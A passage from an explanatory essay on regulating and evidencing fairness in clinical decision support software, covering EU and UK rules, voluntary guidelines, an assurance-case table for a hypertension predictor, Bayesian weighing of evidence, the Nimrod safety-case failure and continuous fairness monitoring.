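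The Act also requires monitoring after the system goes on sale and technical documentation that includes the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. Under strict conditions, Article 10 allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they need it to detect and correct bias. This could help where a lack of such data has prevented a subgroup evaluation, but not if nobody recorded ethnicity.

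Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, encourages codes that promote inclusive and diverse design, for example through diverse development teams and stakeholder participation. Because the codes are voluntary, a developer can meet the binding requirements without a diverse team. A developer that joins a code and recruits such a team would still not be excused for using unrepresentative data.

The EU AI Act generally treats a clinical decision support system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it applied its main duties for high-risk systems to listed uses such as triage from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028,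 respectively. On either timetable, the duties for medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026. Developers should check the current consolidated text before relying on a date, particularly for triage software.

### Safety standards and equality law in the United Kingdom

In England, two compulsory NHS standards govern the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that introduce it. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably qualified clinician. The requirement for this officer is the only firm one about who does the work in any of the rules covered here, and it concerns only one person's profession.

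Neither standard requires results for each patient group, but a developer can treat unequal performance as a hazard. For example, the hazard log could record the possibility that an alert misses Black patients more often than White patients. The alert's sensitivity in each group would be evidence of how large the risk is, and later response times could show whether staff had reduced the risk.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report problems. The MHRA also set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, which published its recommendations in September 2026. These recommendations are for a future framework and do not themselves change the law.

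The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent organisation, published a report at about the same time, after a round table in July. The Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) calls for early involvement of patients and communities from diverse backgrounds. The Observatory also wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory across AI (Bone, 2026, *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*). NHS buyers could ask developers for evidence of early involvement now, but the report does not oblige developers to provide it.

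UK equality law gives group results more weight than Title VI now does. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This applies even if nobody intended the disadvantage. An English hospital might therefore have to justify using an alert with a sensitivity of 80% for White patients and 60% for Black patients. As public bodies, NHS hospitals must also consider equality when they make decisions, and a subgroup evaluation can help show that they did.

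### Voluntary guidance for health AI

STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in 2024, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them. They encourage dataset creators to describe who is in the data, who is missing and why, and encourage developers to compare performance across the groups most at risk of harm. The recommendations are mainly about data, so following them does not require a diverse design team.

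The FUTURE-AI guideline recommends that developers involve people from different disciplines, as well as patients and other users, from the start, but it does not prescribe a demographic mix. It also recommends that they identify possible sources of bias early, collect the information needed to test for them, and keep auditing the system once it is in use.

TRIPOD+AI is narrower because it concerns what researchers report about a prediction model. It includes items on their approach to fairness and on the model's performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals. Researchers should also describe any patient involvement or state that there was none, so a paper can fully follow the checklist even if no patients were involved.

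In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued joint guidance on how hospitals govern their use of AI. It covers assessment of risk and bias, continuing monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. It also recommends a governance group with varied expertise that reflects the needs of the people the AI affects. That group chooses and oversees tools, so its membership is not evidence about the team that designed them.

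### Evidence requirements compared

In the table, "required" means that the rule is or will be binding on those it covers.

| Rule or guideline | Status in December 2026 | Diverse team | Documents | Results by patient group | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 92.210 (US) | In force | Not mentioned | Type not specified | Not specified | Continuing search for tools required |
| Source attributes (US) | In force until 28 December | Not mentioned | Required | Required for test data | Description of plans required |
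| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices (2025) | Not binding | Not mentioned | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| NIST framework (2023 version) | Voluntary | Good practice: demographic and professional | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Not yet applicable to medical devices | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Required |
| AI Act, Article 95 (EU) | Voluntary codes | Good practice: kind not specified | Depends on the code | Depends on the code | Depends on the code |
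| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Compulsory | One qualified clinician required | Required | Not specified | Required for safety |
| STANDING Together | Voluntary | Not the main subject | Recommended | Recommended | Not the main subject |
| FUTURE-AI | Voluntary | Good practice: professional and lived experience | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary | Disclosure of any patient involvement | Recommended | Recommended | Not covered |
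| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Voluntary | Good practice for the hospital's governance group | Recommended | Bias assessment recommended | Recommended |

A developer who sells the same CDSS in several countries could cover most of what the table lists with one set of evidence: a description of the data, sensitivity and false positive rates for each group, and a monitoring plan. Design records would be a useful addition, but most places recommend them rather than legally require them.

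### The missing numerical threshold

None of these rules sets a numerical limit, so two developers can report the same gap between groups and reach opposite conclusions. US employment guidelines from 1978 show why borrowing a number is risky. Under their "four-fifths" rule of thumb, regulators generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

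Suppose an evaluator applies the four-fifths rule to a CDSS with a sensitivity of 90% in Group A and 75% in Group B. Group B's rate is 83% of Group A's (75 ÷ 90), so the system passes. But the system misses 10% of sick patients in Group A and 25% in Group B. If the evaluator compares these miss rates instead, the lower is only 40% of the higher (10 ÷ 25), well below four-fifths.

A limit in percentage points avoids this inconsistency, since the gap is 15 points either way. A single limit for all clinical software would still be hard to set, because the harm from a missed patient or a false alarm varies widely. Regulators could instead require each developer to state and justify a limit before testing.

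## Combining records and measurements in one argument

A developer who has to justify a limit on the gap between patient groups needs a record of how the team chose it, and the other choices behind a fairness measure need similar records. Suppose a hypertension predictor has a sensitivity of 80% in both men and women. Anyone who relies on that result also assumes that the recorded outcome reflects who needs treatment, that men and women are the right groups to compare, that clinics will use the same threshold, and that missed illness matters more than false alarms. The test cannot justify these assumptions, because the team made them before running it.

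Design records are most useful when they fill this gap. ICO gives the example of a claim that the outcome a model predicts does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. A developer would support this claim by documenting how the design work kept such bias out. A log entry explaining why the team rejected cost as the outcome could provide that support, especially if it cited data that a reviewer can check, but a team roster could not.

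### Participation as a right

Some people would find this view of patient involvement too narrow. *The impact of public involvement in health research* (Russell, Fudge and Greenhalgh, 2020) contrasts a benefits-based view, in which involvement is a means to better research, with a rights-based view, in which it is an end in itself. On the rights-based view, people should have a say in institutions that affect their lives. Some of its supporters conclude that nobody needs to measure what involvement achieves.

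Some contributions matter without changing any measurement. For example, patient members might ask clinics to tell people when the predictor has influenced their care. This is a reasonable request, but it would not change the predictor's sensitivity, so a developer who logged only the objections that changed a test result would leave it out. Russell and colleagues warn that a focus on measurable impact encourages organisations to do what they can easily count, such as running workshops.

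However, participation can be unjust. Russell and colleagues report that the people who get involved in health research are predominantly white, middle-class and retired, and often have a background in health or research. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how British colonial administrators in Africa used local chiefs to enforce their rules and presented this as participation. It also quotes Sherry Arnstein's argument that participation without a redistribution of power lets powerful people claim to have considered all sides while nothing changes. So even on the rights-based view, a developer needs evidence that the patients who took part had power.

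Evidence about the effects of participation is useful even to people who value participation for its own sake. *Exploring areas of consensus and conflict around values underpinning public involvement* acknowledges their view but argues that, without such evidence, it is hard to protect the integrity of involvement, avoid harm and secure enough resources.

Design-team records and statistical fairness measures support different claims. Patients may have had a fair say in the design of a predictor that misses half of the sick patients in one group. They may also have been excluded from every decision about a predictor that works equally well for everyone. A fairness case should therefore include participation as a separate claim, so that neither a well-run patient panel nor a good test result can make up for the lack of the other.

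### The hypertension case rebuilt

The argument below shows how a developer could combine records and measurements for the hypertension predictor. Its top claim is that general practices in Bradford can use the predictor to decide whom to invite for a blood pressure check without treating any group of patients with type 2 diabetes unfairly. The evidence column lists what a developer would need, most of which is not publicly available.

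| Claim | Evidence | Warrant | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome:** recorded high blood pressure reflects the need for treatment equally well in every group | The team's reasons for choosing this outcome; new blood pressure checks on a random sample of patients | If the records are right for a random sample, they are probably right for other patients | Many people with undiagnosed hypertension declined the check |
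| **Groups:** the team compares the groups that the predictor is most likely to fail | A dated list with reasons, including people who work nights and people with few clinic visits | Patients and nurses know where care breaks down | The predictor fails a group that nobody thought of or recorded |
| **Missing values:** gaps in a patient's record do not make the patient look healthy | Old and new rules for missing values, both tested on patients with few visits | These patients have the most gaps, so a bad rule would harm them most | Clinics have no time for the extra measurements that the new rule requires |
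| **Measure and threshold:** sensitivity at this threshold is the right comparison | A plan dated before the test, with clinical reasons and rejected alternatives | A missed illness does more harm than an unnecessary check | Unnecessary checks take appointments from sicker patients |
| **Results:** sensitivity is at least 75% in every group and differs by no more than five points | Results for each group, with confidence intervals, from patients not used in development | The test patients resemble those whom the practices will assess | The smallest group had too few patients with hypertension |
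| **Response:** staff check flagged patients equally promptly in every group | Time from flag to check for each group in a pilot | A flag helps only if someone acts on it | The pilot practices had more nurses than most |
| **Monitoring:** someone will find and correct gaps that appear later | A plan that names a person with paid time and the power to withdraw the predictor | Someone with time and authority is likely to act | Successful treatment makes correct flags look like false alarms |
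| **Participation:** people with type 2 diabetes had a real say in these choices | Decisions that needed their agreement, payment records and their own account | People who can block a decision have a say in it | Nobody who rarely sees a doctor took part |

The claims depend on one another. If the outcome claim fails, the sensitivities may still be calculated correctly, but they no longer show who gets the care they need. The evidence for the outcome therefore includes new measurements as well as the team's reasons, because even a careful team can choose a bad outcome.

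None of the eight claims has enough published evidence to support it. The results claim would probably be false for the published version, because that version's estimated sensitivity across all patients is only about 15%.

A better model would still need a very large test. With a five-point limit, as in the earlier example, the team would need about 1,100 sick patients in each group. At a base rate of 5%, that means 22,000 patients per group, or 44,000 for two equal groups. The 42,000 patient records that Kaas and colleagues describe would be slightly too few, even if each record came from a different patient and the team kept none for training.

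The argument also needs a reason to believe that the eight claims together are enough to support the top claim. *Assurance 2.0* treats this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. While a case is unfinished, a developer can insert a placeholder to mark that something is missing. A reviewer of this case might point out that it omits clinicians, whom the predictor could also treat unfairly. The top claim avoids this problem only because it is limited to patients.

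Small doubts about each claim add up. If the eight claims are independent, a reviewer who is 95% confident in each should be only 66% confident that all eight are true (0.95⁸). Deleting a claim from the table would raise that figure, but the doubt about the deleted claim would remain.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

*Assurance 2.0* recommends asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, as well as if it were true. A simple Bayesian calculation, which updates a probability using new evidence, shows why. Nobody knows the real figures for fairness evidence, so the numbers here are invented.

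In a hypothetical set of 200 CDSS projects, 100 produced a fair system and 100 an unfair one. Without other evidence, a reviewer would give each project a 50% chance of being fair. In this example, 90 of the fair projects and 75 of the unfair ones have records of a diverse team. Of the 165 projects with such records, 90 are fair, so the records raise the probability of fairness from 50% to about 55%. The increase is small because most of the unfair projects have these records too.

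A subgroup test is more informative if 90 fair systems and only 20 unfair ones pass it. A pass then raises the probability that a system is fair to 90 in 110, or about 82%. But label bias can cause more unfair systems to pass, because the test compares their predictions with a faulty outcome. If 60 unfair systems pass, the probability is only 90 in 150, or 60%.

A reviewer may not know whether the label is biased. If the two possibilities seem equally likely, the expected share of unfair systems that pass is 40%, halfway between the 20% for a sound label and the 60% for a biased one. A convincing record of label checking might raise the probability of a sound label to 90%, which would lower the expected share to 24% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%).

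| Evidence (invented figures) | Fair systems with this evidence | Unfair systems with this evidence | Probability of fairness, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of a diverse team | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Passed test, sound label | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Passed test, biased label | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Passed test, label equally likely to be sound or biased | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Passed test, label 90% likely to be sound | 90% | 24% | 79% |

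The label record raises the probability that the system is fair from 69% to 79%, because it makes the test result more trustworthy. Adding the team records to a passed test with a sound label would raise the probability only from 82% to 84%, assuming the team records and the test result are independent once the reviewer knows whether the system is fair. The calculation probably understates the value of checking the label, since a biased label also makes a system more likely to be unfair.

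To raise the probability of a sound label from 50% to 90%, a label record, like any other evidence, must be nine times as common in projects with sound labels as in projects with biased ones. Minutes stating that the team "discussed the outcome" would fall well short of that ratio, because a team with a biased label could easily have them too. New blood pressure measurements from a random sample might reach it, because they could have revealed the bias.

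These calculations are better for comparing evidence than for deciding whether to release a system. *Assurance 2.0* generally prefers ratings such as low, medium and high to numerical probabilities. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method of calculating confidence would be trustworthy in practice. Even if the numbers were reliable, someone would have to decide whether 79% is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves such thresholds to practitioners, who must consider the system's context and the risks of using it.

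### The Nimrod aircraft and other warnings

An assurance case can also create false confidence. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, summarises the findings of the official inquiry he led. The manufacturers had taken four years to write the safety case, and nobody at the aircraft's home base was involved. The safety case left 40% of the risks, including the one that caused the fire, without a proper solution.

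The Nimrod inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. A fairness case could fail in the same way if its writers assumed that a model was fair because it did not use race, and never consulted the nurses who would work with it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. In *NYTimes*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a prescribed process avoids this problem because developers do not choose which information to give the regulator. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why the bias did not badly affect the specialists who approve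 civil aviation designs if it was such a big problem.

Ladkin's question leaves open whether those specialists are biased. Leveson's alternative, a compulsory test, would stop a developer from leaving out bad results, but it could still use the wrong outcome. If the rules had required only equal calibration for cost, the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs would have passed. A regulator could combine the approaches by requiring both some subgroup results and an argument for the choice of outcome.

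Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who support safety cases, call this risk credible in *Safety Cases* and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. Much of that evidence comes from interviews and detailed anecdotes. They reject some other objections, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project.

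Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. This comparison matters to a hospital with little staff time. If it has only the 115 hours that Stanford's audit took in an average setting, it should probably use them to test the model for each patient group before writing a long argument about the model.

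### Defeaters and independent reviewers

Supporters of assurance cases have tried to reduce confirmation bias. *Assurance 2.0* suggests that a separate team write the countercase. That team has an easier job than the developer, because one strong defeater can refute the top claim. For the hypertension predictor, the team might look only for patients with high blood pressure whom the clinics had never diagnosed.

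*Defeater Cards* draws on 46 papers to set 16 criteria for recording defeaters. A card should record who raised the defeater and their expertise, which version of the system it concerns, what risk remains after any repair, and what would reopen the question. The paper tries the cards on two systems but leaves user studies for future work, so nobody yet knows whether they help reviewers make better decisions.

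Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for judging how much each one matters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as 18 out of 20. But if one of the two unresolved defeaters is label bias, the 18 resolved ones may hardly matter. A developer could also raise the score by adding trivial defeaters that are easy to resolve.

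Independent reviewers are a better safeguard, as long as they can choose what to challenge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example from outside healthcare. Each reviewer read an AI company's safety case and noted concerns independently. The reviewers later thought of alternative explanations and developed the three most promising into countercases.

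*LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that when a case runs to hundreds of pages, reviewers may check the presentation instead of the argument. This is a good reason to keep a fairness case to a page or two, with links to the evidence.

Despite the Nimrod disaster, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended short "risk cases", with front-line staff taking a major part in writing them. The new name was meant to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. A developer of the hypertension predictor could likewise claim that the team has found and controlled the main risks of unfair treatment, rather than that the predictor is fair. Nurses and patients could then help list the risks, where their knowledge is most likely to be useful.

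These safeguards are sensible, but researchers still need to test whether they improve decisions. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a CDSS with a hidden label bias. The first group would get an ordinary folder of documents, and the second would get an assurance case with defeaters. If the second group did not find the bias more often, the extra work of building the assurance case would be hard to justify.

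### Continuous monitoring

A fairness case also becomes out of date when the software or the patients change. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, offer a framework for keeping it current. It builds on Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, the method that Kaas and colleagues used, and has two stages:

1. While planning the system, a team from several disciplines and affected groups agrees on the fairness goal, the supporting claims and the evidence each claim needs.
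2. During development and use, software collects that evidence from test results, model cards and similar documents, and keeps a log of the results for each group.

In the framework's case study, Sabuncuoglu and colleagues examined a language model that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They wanted it to treat news from richer and poorer parts of the world fairly, since biased labels could steer investment away from poorer countries. The model had scored 0.88 on its original data, but it labelled only 57% of a set of Indian news stories correctly. Three group-fairness measures still showed no significant difference between groups.

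The low score on Indian news points to a possible problem that those three fairness measures did not show. The score does not prove bias, because the people who labelled the two datasets may have used different standards. But someone who saw only the fairness measures could have concluded there was nothing to investigate. An explicit claim that the model works equally well on news from India would have made the low score hard to ignore.

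For the hypertension predictor, software could update the sensitivities and response times every month, alert the team when a gap exceeded the agreed limit, and mark the results claim as unsupported whenever the developer released a new version. It could not detect from the same records whether clinics were failing to diagnose hypertension in one group, so the practices would have to repeat the blood pressure checks on a random sample of patients. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach still requires expertise and that the people running it must protect sensitive data and avoid collecting more information than anyone can use.
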